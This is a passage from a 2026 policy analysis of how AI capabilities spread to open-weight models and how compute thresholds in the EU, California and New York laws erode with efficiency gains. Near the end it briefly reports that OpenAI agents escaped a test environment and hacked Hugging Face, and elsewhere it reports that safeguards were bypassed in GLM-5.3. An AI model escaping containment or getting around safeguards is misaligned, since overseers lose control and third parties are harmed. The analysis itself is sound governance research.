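| Measurement artefact | The break disappears on other text or with a corrected tokenizer | The kind of text mattered little for open-weight models; Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster |
| Reinforcement learning | Capability rises at constant loss, mostly on tasks that computers can check | GPT-4o and o3; Epoch AI's measures of mathematics and programming |
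| More inference compute | Gains shrink when models have a fixed token budget | No speed-up on WeirdML; Redwood Research doubts that this explains most progress |
| AI-assisted research | Progress keeps accelerating as researchers use more AI | METR's estimate of about 80 per cent; Tadepalli's of less than half |

Several of these explanations are probably true. Outsiders can be fairly confident that most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from post-training and inference, because loss hardly changed while capability rose a great deal. They can't yet tell how much of the later fall in loss came from better methods and how much from larger runs. A forecaster who began with even odds on efficiency and compute has little reason to change them for OpenAI.

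METR's statement about training compute favours efficiency as the explanation for Anthropic's faster progress. But Anthropic withheld the evidence because it might help competitors, which suggests that at least some of the methods are still secret. A probable but secret efficiency gain slightly lowers the first illustrative forecaster's estimate of catastrophe risk, because a secret method does little to help other actors. If she accepts METR's view that AI now substantially speeds up Anthropic's research, she may need to raise her risk figure for secret gains to account for the possibility that one developer pulls far ahead.

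## How quickly capabilities have spread

Outsiders can measure how soon other developers catch up with the leading AI companies, even though they can't say exactly why AI progress sped up in 2026. Since 2023, the best open-weight models have stayed between a few months and about a year behind the best closed models, which developers offer only through their own services. Much of that spread happened because companies chose to publish their models, rather than because cheaper training put new developers within reach of the frontier.

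### Measuring the delay

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best models from January to May 2026. For each day, it takes the open-weight model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and finds the latest date on which that score would have matched the best in the world. If the best open-weight model on 1 May matches the highest score as of 1 January, the delay for that day is four months.

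Epoch AI defines "level" generously. It recalculates the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts the open-weight model as level if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of them. This makes it easier for a model with few or inconsistent results to count as level. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the delay rose to six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that reasoning models have been gaining. Six or seven months is probably the better estimate of how far behind the open-weight models were.

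The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached similar results with its own tests. In spring 2026, it found that DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the Chinese company's June release to be about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had come out six months before it. Epoch AI's generous method gave an average delay of three months for 2023 to 2025, so the delay doesn't seem to be shrinking.

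Developers can make the delay look shorter by training their models to score highly on well-known tests. Z.ai said GLM-5.2 was between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, which would have put it about two months behind. But CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language. The table compares CAISI's scores on PortBench with those on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs.

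| Model | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |

GPT-5.5 leads GLM-5.2 by 6 points on the public test and 36 on the private one. The lead is smaller on the public test partly because scores there are closer to the ceiling, so comparing odds is fairer. GPT-5.5's odds of success are 1.4 times as high as GLM-5.2's on the public test and 5 times as high on the private one, as one would expect if Z.ai had trained for the public test. But Opus 4.8's odds are 2.2 times as high as GLM-5.2's on both. GPT-5.5 may instead be unusually good at rewriting programs, and two tests aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

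Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and that the leading companies don't always release their best models. For both reasons, the real delay is probably longer than the measured one.

### Models on a consumer graphics card

The delay is longer for someone who wants to run a model at home. In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on a single gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, with frontier models on several general benchmarks. The card cost less than $2,500, and the models it could run matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the delay in real use may be somewhat longer.

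The best open-weight models are now far too large for such a card. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, the model would fill the memory of about 44 of these cards. Most people who use it will have to rent hardware or pay someone else to run it.

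Training a model takes far more compute than running it, so people who can run a capable model at home may still be unable to train one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b can run on a gaming graphics card, but training it took about $5.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. A card that sustained $10^{14}$ operations a second would need about 174 years to do that much computation. Home users have capable models because companies with large clusters trained them and released them for free.

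### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek is the best-known example of a developer that caught up using relatively little compute. It released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4o. On the research firm SemiAnalysis's combined benchmark score, V3 got 94.1 and GPT-4o got 95.5. V3's final training run took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, less than a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for the original GPT-4.

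DeepSeek's technical report put the cost of the final training run at 5.6 million dollars, based on 2.8 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of 2 dollars an hour. This figure excludes earlier research and experiments, as the report states, and also salaries and the cost of owning the chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips for the equivalent of 57 days. At an illustrative 30,000 dollars each, buying them would have cost about 60 million dollars. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the same generation, nearly 25 times as many as the final run used.

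Epoch AI credits three methods with much of the saving. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Using all of them on the same training data would have required 18 times as many operations. Multi-head latent attention compresses what the model stores about earlier text, so the model needs less memory. Mixed-precision training does much of the arithmetic with shorter numbers, which chips process faster, so it reduces chip-hours without reducing the number of operations.

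R1 followed in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1. It is V3 with added reinforcement learning for reasoning. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. DeepSeek later put the cost of the extra training at $294,000, which again excludes the base model and the research behind it.

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, may have helped DeepSeek. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek has said that it didn't do so deliberately for R1, but that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. No outsider has measured how much difference this made. DeepSeek also openly used distillation to train six smaller open models on about 800,000 examples produced with the help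 of R1.

DeepSeek's case shows that a company with good researchers and a few thousand chips could reproduce a seven-month-old frontier model for a small fraction of what the largest developers were spending. A small group might not have been able to do the same, because it would have had to find the same methods without DeepSeek's stock of chips for experiments. After DeepSeek published the methods, a follower could skip most of that work.

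Later models suggest that V3 was not a fluke. The next table uses Epoch AI's figures, which for GPT-5 are speculative.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | 133 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | $4.2 \times 10^{24}$ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 148 |

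DeepSeek gained 13 points in a year with only about a quarter more training compute. Moonshot came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the compute. Some of this progress must reflect models reasoning for longer when they are used, and some may reflect distillation or training for benchmarks. But it's hard to explain all of it without large efficiency gains, unless the Chinese companies used much more compute than Epoch AI thinks.

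### Open-weight models in late 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the publication of the weights on 5 November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives the model 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These are Moonshot's own figures, and neither rival is its company's most capable model. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's Mythos family ranks above Opus.

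K3.1 Pro is the same pretrained model as K3 with more post-training. Moonshot says it used substantially more compute for this post-training, so the improvement isn't purely an efficiency gain. But it shows how much a developer can improve an existing model in three months. Anyone with the K3 weights can start from the same point without paying for pretraining, although few have Moonshot's methods or chips.

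Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, is cheaper and less capable. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65 per cent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5, which passed 85 per cent. Ergo therefore cost about an eighth as much for each task passed, which is attractive if a user can easily spot the failures. Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Ergo on two other coding tests.

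The price advantage varies widely between open-weight models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, which may not reflect what it costs to run the models.

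### Hacking ability

Catastrophe risk depends on whether dangerous abilities spread as fast as ordinary ones. The best evidence is on hacking, where open-weight models trail closed ones by about as much as they do in general. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The delay had been 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) reported a delay of that length for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

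Average scores can hide differences in the most dangerous skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32 per cent on a test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. But K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, full control of the target program, in any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models achieved it in 20 on average. K3 also completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models. The simulated network had no active defenders, so these results overstate what the models could do against a well-protected company.

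That difference in skill didn't last long. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. K3.1 Pro's weights came out five months after Mythos 5. AISI concludes that this delay has broadly held while open-weight models have become more capable.

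Moonshot had tried to limit this by removing material related to cyberattacks from the model's training, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). On the company's internal test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 had solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks. The released version of K3.1 Pro solved 81 per cent, and a version trained with the material solved 90.5 per cent. Removing the material therefore reduced the three-month gain over K3 by less than a fifth.

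### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated exploits on its own, and gave it only to selected organisations that protect important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic researchers, reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. By one measure, their head start over other users was short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and some sceptics cited in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) considered it equal to Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. In June Anthropic released Mythos 5 and, for general use, Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards.

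GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 were still closed models, so their developers could block dangerous requests and ban users. An open-weight model with the same kind of ability was available by September, about five months after the announcement. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts. None of these techniques worked against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this comparison, but CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 never refused to help in ten exploit-development tasks. People who download a model's weights can also remove any safeguards its developer built in.

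GLM-5.3 may not have fully matched Mythos Preview. If Barry's delay of six to seven months is measured back from GLM-5.3's release, the model was level with the closed models of about February or March, just before Mythos Preview. It was still capable enough to be useful to attackers. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that it produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly 1,000 dollars each.

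Five months is much less than the 1.05 years that adversaries need on average in Commey's model of restricted release. If defenders need a year on average, cutting the adversaries' average to five months lowers the defenders' chance of finishing first from 51 to 29 per cent. One episode can't establish an average, but it suggests that the 1.05-year assumption was optimistic for hacking. Defenders also benefit when the weights become public. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used open-weight models to fend off an attack in 2026.

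### Biology

Much less is publicly known about how quickly AI capabilities relevant to biological weapons have spread. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI tested whether the model complied but didn't check whether its answers were correct.

In August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tested ability more directly in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, they trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology. It still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, and only slightly better than other open-weight models. That result now offers little reassurance, because newer open-weight models are a good deal more capable than the one OpenAI tested. Kimi K2.5 scores 148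 on the ECI, compared with 141 for gpt-oss-120b.

Kimi K2.5 also scores higher on the ECI than Claude Opus 4. Anthropic introduced stricter protections for Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help novices make such weapons. If biological ability rises with general ability, open-weight models have been comparable to Opus 4 in biology since at least July 2025, when Alibaba released a Qwen3 model that also scored higher. But the ECI mostly measures mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and a novice would still need materials and laboratory skill. The delay for general ability is a reasonable first guess for biology, though there is less evidence for it there than for hacking.

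### Chips and data centres

The main argument also assumes that compute stays concentrated and visible. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 large AI clusters. In March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the dataset and China had 15 per cent. Companies owned 80 per cent, up from 40 per cent in 2019. The largest cluster, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts of power.

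A site of that size is hard to hide, and Epoch AI says that tracking the construction of large data centres gives early signs of how quickly AI capacity is growing. Smaller clusters are harder to find. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues estimated that their data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing power.

Larger training runs are therefore easier to spot. Judging by the figures Sastry and colleagues give for similar chips, the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used for V3 would draw about 2.6 megawatts before cooling, which an ordinary commercial data centre can supply. Concentration at the top gives governments little help in spotting a run of that size. Later open-weight models have come within a few points of GPT-5 on the ECI with less than twice as much compute as V3.

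Smuggling also matters more as training becomes more efficient, because the same number of chips can train a more capable model. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), from the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That is fewer chips than xAI has in a single cluster, so smuggling on this scale would not have overturned the American lead. But it would be enough for 68 clusters of the size DeepSeek used for V3, and even the lowest estimate would be enough for almost five.

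Hidden chips could also make efficiency gains look larger than they are. Constantin notes that the White House accused Moonshot in July 2026 of using banned Nvidia chips. If the accusation is true and Moonshot had more compute than outsiders assumed, some of its success came from the extra compute rather than from efficiency. This is less of a problem for DeepSeek's V3, because Nvidia designed the H800 chips used to train it to comply with the export rules in force when they went on sale.

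### How much of the spread comes from efficiency

Capabilities have reached new users and developers by several routes, and only some of them depend on efficiency.

| Route | What the recipient needs | Dependence on efficiency | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with better methods | Thousands of chips and skilled researchers | Full | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Distillation | A stronger model's answers and chips for training | Partial | DeepSeek's small versions of R1 |
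| Published weights | Enough chips to run the model | None, once the model exists | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Leak or theft | Enough chips to run the model | None, once the model exists | Meta's first Llama model, leaked in 2023 |

Published weights account for nearly all the spread to individuals and small groups. Efficiency and distillation first let a handful of mid-sized companies get close to the frontier, and these companies then made their models available to everyone else by publishing the weights. Z.ai, for example, had only $105 million of revenue in 2025, according to CAISI, and would have struggled to produce a leading open-weight model if training one had cost as much as training GPT-5.

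Distillation also lets followers copy progress that came from compute. The Decoder reports a US official's allegation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable. Fable 5 had been public for only five weeks when K3 appeared, so distillation from it could have affected only the last part of K3's training. But if followers can copy much of a stronger model's ability from its answers, it matters little to them whether the leader used a bigger cluster or a better method.

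This narrows the gap in risk between the two kinds of surprise. The first illustrative forecaster put the risk of misuse at 4 per cent after an efficiency surprise and 2 per cent after a compute surprise, because she expected progress from compute to stay with the leader. If she now thinks that open-weight developers would reproduce much of that progress within a year, she might raise the second figure to 3 per cent. Her total risk after a compute surprise would then rise from 11 to 12 per cent, and her estimate before learning the source would rise from 12.5 to 13 per cent. Learning that efficiency was responsible would add one percentage point instead of 1.5.

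She might reverse that change if companies stopped publishing open-weight models. Small groups would then have to wait until they could afford to train such models themselves, and how long that took would depend mostly on efficiency.

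## Compute thresholds in law

Several strong open-weight models were trained with too little compute to come under the main laws on frontier AI. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 both fell below the European Union's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP. California and New York set theirs at $10^{26}$ FLOP, which even OpenAI's GPT-5 may not have reached.

### Who the laws cover

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, but it has to persuade the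 Commission.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Anyone who trains one must publish basic facts about it, such as its release date and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly report to the state on risks from models they use internally. The maximum penalty is a million dollars per violation.

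New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act adopts California's two tiers of developer and does not cover companies that only use, host or build on other companies' models, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois has a similar framework, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026).

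### What counts as training

All three laws count later training as well as pretraining. SB 53 includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, and *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the same approach in New York. If a company pretrains a model with $8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and then uses $3 \times 10^{25}$ for reinforcement learning, the total is $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ and the model is covered. Without this rule, developers could stay below the threshold by moving compute from pretraining to post-training.

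Distillation is harder to count toward a compute threshold. The New York State Senate's original print of the RAISE Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, this applied when the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million. The final act adopts California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and California's definition doesn't mention distillation.

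The EU Act's preamble counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but this adds very little. If each of the roughly 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to distil R1 was 10,000 tokens long, generating them took about $6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the EU threshold. None of these laws counts the compute used to train the teacher model towards the student model's total.

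A company that modifies an open-weight model may also avoid the legal obligations of a provider. The European Commission's guidelines treat the company as the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than about a third of the original training compute, and removing a model's safeguards takes far less than that.

### Who can change the number

The European Commission can amend the threshold in the EU AI Act without a new law, although the European Parliament and the member states can object. The Act lists algorithmic improvements as a reason for amending it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on its capabilities, number of users and other criteria. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, contrasts this approach with American bills, which often set a high compute threshold and add a cost or revenue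 test.

In California, only the Legislature can change the compute threshold. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The law instead requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that New York gives rulemaking authority to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. But the $10^{26}$ threshold is in the statute, so lowering it would probably take another amendment.

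California's review could easily make the efficiency problem worse. SB 53 tasks the department with keeping the definition at "the frontier of artificial intelligence development". As the largest training runs grow, the obvious way to do that is to raise the threshold. But efficiency gains are a reason to lower it, because they let smaller runs produce dangerous capabilities. The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

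### How a fixed threshold erodes

If a dangerous capability needs $10^{26}$ FLOP today, it will need only $10^{25}$ once efficiency has improved tenfold. The table shows how long that takes at three rates within the range of published estimates.

| Efficiency gain per year | Time until $10^{25}$ FLOP is enough | Compute needed after 15 months (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ |
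| 10-fold | 1 year | $5.6 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 50-fold | 7 months | $7.5 \times 10^{23}$ |

The department's first recommendations are due fifteen months after SB 53 was signed in September 2025. Even at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress, a capability that needed $10^{26}$ FLOP at signing would need only about a quarter of that by the deadline. The requirement might fall more slowly if much of the gain came from methods that work well only in large training runs.

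Growth in compute has a different effect. Suppose company A trains its best model with $10^{27}$ FLOP, company B with $2 \times 10^{25}$ and company C with $2 \times 10^{24}$. The threshold stays at $10^{26}$ FLOP, which is also the compute initially needed to train a model with the dangerous capability.

| Change | Companies that can reach the capability | Companies the law covers | Companies it misses |
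|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | A | None |
| Everyone has 10 times the compute | A and B | A and B | None |
| Methods are 10 times as efficient | A and B | A | B |
| Both | A, B and C | A and B | C |

A developer that reaches a given capability by buying more compute crosses the legal threshold at the same time. If better methods let it reach that capability with a tenth of the compute, it stays below the threshold, and the regulator would have to lower the threshold tenfold to cover it.

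Compute growth causes a different problem. A fixed threshold eventually covers many models that are no longer near the frontier. In 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed $10^{25}$ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 would exceed $10^{26}$. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would cover about 15 new models a year. This would keep the regulator's workload steady, but the threshold would rise with the largest run even as the compute needed for a dangerous capability fell.

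### The dispute over $10^{25}$

In its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed federal duties for developers that train models with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP and either earn more than 500 million dollars a year from AI or spend more than a billion dollars a year on AI research and development. Anthropic acknowledged that dangerous models may come to need less compute, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. Under the proposal, a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

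The argument became public in November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on 30 November David Sacks, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, objected that a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP would impose costs on smaller developers that large companies could absorb more easily. He also said the threshold was about a hundredth of the roughly $10^{27}$ FLOP associated with leading models.

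Sacks's objection is weak against the June framework, because an independent developer would not meet its second condition. Z.ai, which had 105 million dollars of revenue in 2025, would not meet it either unless it spent more than a billion dollars a year on research and development. The condition could still cover a start-up that had little revenue but spent heavily on research. The objection would be much stronger against a law that used only a compute threshold of $10^{25}$.

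Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than $10^{26}$ FLOP. His statement is compatible with an estimate of $10^{27}$ FLOP for the leading models. Anthropic sells models in several sizes, so its largest ones may have used far more, and the estimate may describe other companies' models. One figure may also include post-training while the other doesn't. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without training compute figures for each model.

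McCandlish's statement is a better argument for the lower threshold than future efficiency gains are. If it is correct, most of the year's Claude models are not frontier models under California's SB 53, although Anthropic is one of the world's leading developers. Most of the law's duties apply model by model. It encourages frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving their smaller models but doesn't require them to. But its whistleblower protections cover warnings about catastrophic risk from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models.

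### A first filter

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against such rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. For example, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperformed the older Falcon 180B. The Llama model took about a fifth as much compute to train, by the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. Better data, distillation and tool use can improve a model while adding little to its training compute. She also thought nobody could reliably predict which dangerous abilities would appear at a given scale.

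Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler agreed in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute is an imperfect proxy, but defended it as a first filter. Developers can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test its capabilities. Compute is also fairly easy to measure, and a high threshold spares most companies. Heim and Koessler would use compute only to decide which models deserve a closer look. Regulators would then rely on tests of each model to decide what precautions it needs.

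The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hooker mainly objected to using a fixed number as a stand-in for risk, which Heim and Koessler don't defend either. But efficiency gains are a serious problem even if the threshold is only a filter. A threshold that is too low makes regulators look at some harmless models before letting them go, while one that is too high keeps a dangerous model from reaching the second stage, so better tests there can't correct the mistake. This is a reason to set the threshold low and keep the first duties light. California already keeps them light for small frontier developers, which owe the public little more than a short report on each new model.

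Hooker suggested replacing fixed thresholds with moving ones, such as a threshold that covers a certain percentage of models, and combining compute with other measures in a risk index. A percentage threshold has the same weakness as one tied to the largest training run, because a model outside the top few per cent can still be dangerous. A risk index could reflect efficiency gains if it included measured capabilities.

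### Capability from inference

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord described how a model can become more capable without further training. If its user lets it reason for longer or make many attempts, it can do things that would otherwise require a larger model. The extra compute is used for inference, so it does not add to the training total. Suppose that 100 times as much inference compute improves a model as much as 10 times as much training compute. A model trained with $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP could then perform like one trained with $2 \times 10^{26}$ and still be outside California's definition.

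The legal thresholds count some of the compute behind a model's ability to reason at length. SB 53 includes the reinforcement learning that developers use to teach this ability. Ord also distinguishes inference during training from inference after release. A developer can have a model work on problems for a long time and then train it on the best answers, and the EU's definition could cover the compute used to produce those answers. None of the legal definitions covers the inference that customers pay for after release.

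This gap matters most for actors with money. Ord points out that if a capability requires a lot of inference, stolen or published weights are less useful to people who can't afford to run the model for long. A small group gains more from an efficient model that answers well without much inference.

### Testing models or measuring companies

Regulators could base duties on what a model can do. A capability test would cover capable models however efficiently they were trained, and it wouldn't need updating every time methods improved. But developers can't run the test until the model exists, and careless or dishonest developers may not bring out everything the model can do. The law would also have to specify who must run the test. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology is meant to prefer definitions that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify, which favours compute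 and revenue over capability.

The EU's power to designate individual models partly makes up for this. The Commission could designate a model like Kimi K2.5, which is below the threshold but close to GPT-5 in general capability. But it would first have to know about the model, and if the developer had already published the weights, designation would not retrieve them.

Legal thresholds based on the cost of a training run stop covering models of a given capability sooner than thresholds based on FLOP, because cost falls with cheaper chips as well as with more efficient algorithms. New York's original definition covered only models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and more than 100 million dollars of compute. At the price DeepSeek reported for V3's final run, $10^{26}$ FLOP would cost about 170 million dollars. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations each year, that cost would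 fall below 100 million dollars in about 19 months, and a model trained with that much compute would no longer qualify.

A company's revenue or research budget doesn't shrink when its methods improve. Legal duties based on these measures would therefore still apply to a leading developer that found a secret method and began training dangerous models on a fraction of its cluster. SB 53 doesn't base duties on size alone, because its revenue test applies only to companies that have trained a model above $10^{26}$ FLOP. A proposed California ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists compute as one of several measures of a company's scale, alongside its valuation, capital, research spending, revenue and number of AI employees. It adds a separate requirement about capability.

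Size tests suit the danger that one leading developer pulls far ahead, but they are much less useful against wider access. A test of $500 million in revenue is likely to exempt the mid-sized companies that have made capable open-weight models widely available. Lowering the revenue threshold would cover more of these companies, but it would also strengthen Sacks's objection. A low compute threshold, with designation as a backstop, is better suited to the danger that many other developers catch up.

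### What is lost when a law misses a model

Current laws mostly require developers to assess risks and disclose information. SB 53 doesn't prohibit anyone from training or releasing a model, so the main things lost when it doesn't cover a model are reports to the state and a published safety plan. Someone building a weapon would be unlikely to provide either, even if the law required it.

Lowering the compute threshold wouldn't close every gap. In 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's definition of harm probably explains this better than the amount of compute does, because most kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or more than a billion dollars in damage.

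An efficiency gain that takes some models outside these laws therefore gives the first illustrative forecaster little reason to raise her misuse figure much. She would have more reason if the duties became stricter. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends independent safety testing throughout a model's development, and baseline standards for all AI companies. If lawmakers require this testing only above a fixed compute threshold, an efficiency surprise could let a developer skip a test that would have found a dangerous capability before release.

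## Proposals to cap or pace training

When a model is trained with less compute than the threshold in a current law, regulators mostly lose information. Stricter proposals would forbid training above a certain amount of compute, and a model trained below that limit could be one that governments wanted to prevent. If an efficiency surprise makes these limits unworkable, governments also lose an option they might later need. They lose less from a compute surprise, as long as the extra chips are in large clusters that governments can find and switch off.

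### A treaty with a compute cap

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a worldwide ban on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a similar treaty with specific numbers. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and they think developers are not on track to make superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task) safe before someone builds it. The United States and China would lead a coalition that enforces these rules:

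| Size of training run (FLOP) | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below $10^{22}$ | No approval needed |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above $10^{24}$ | Prohibited |

The cap is low enough that it would be illegal to train DeepSeek-R1 (about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (about $5 \times 10^{24}$) again, although people could go on using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious number because nobody knows at what scale dangerous capabilities appear. Information from Anthropic has since given their caution some support. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese AI publication 机器之心, reports that the Claude models Sam McCandlish said took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP include ones that advanced the frontier, so a cap at that level would have allowed them.

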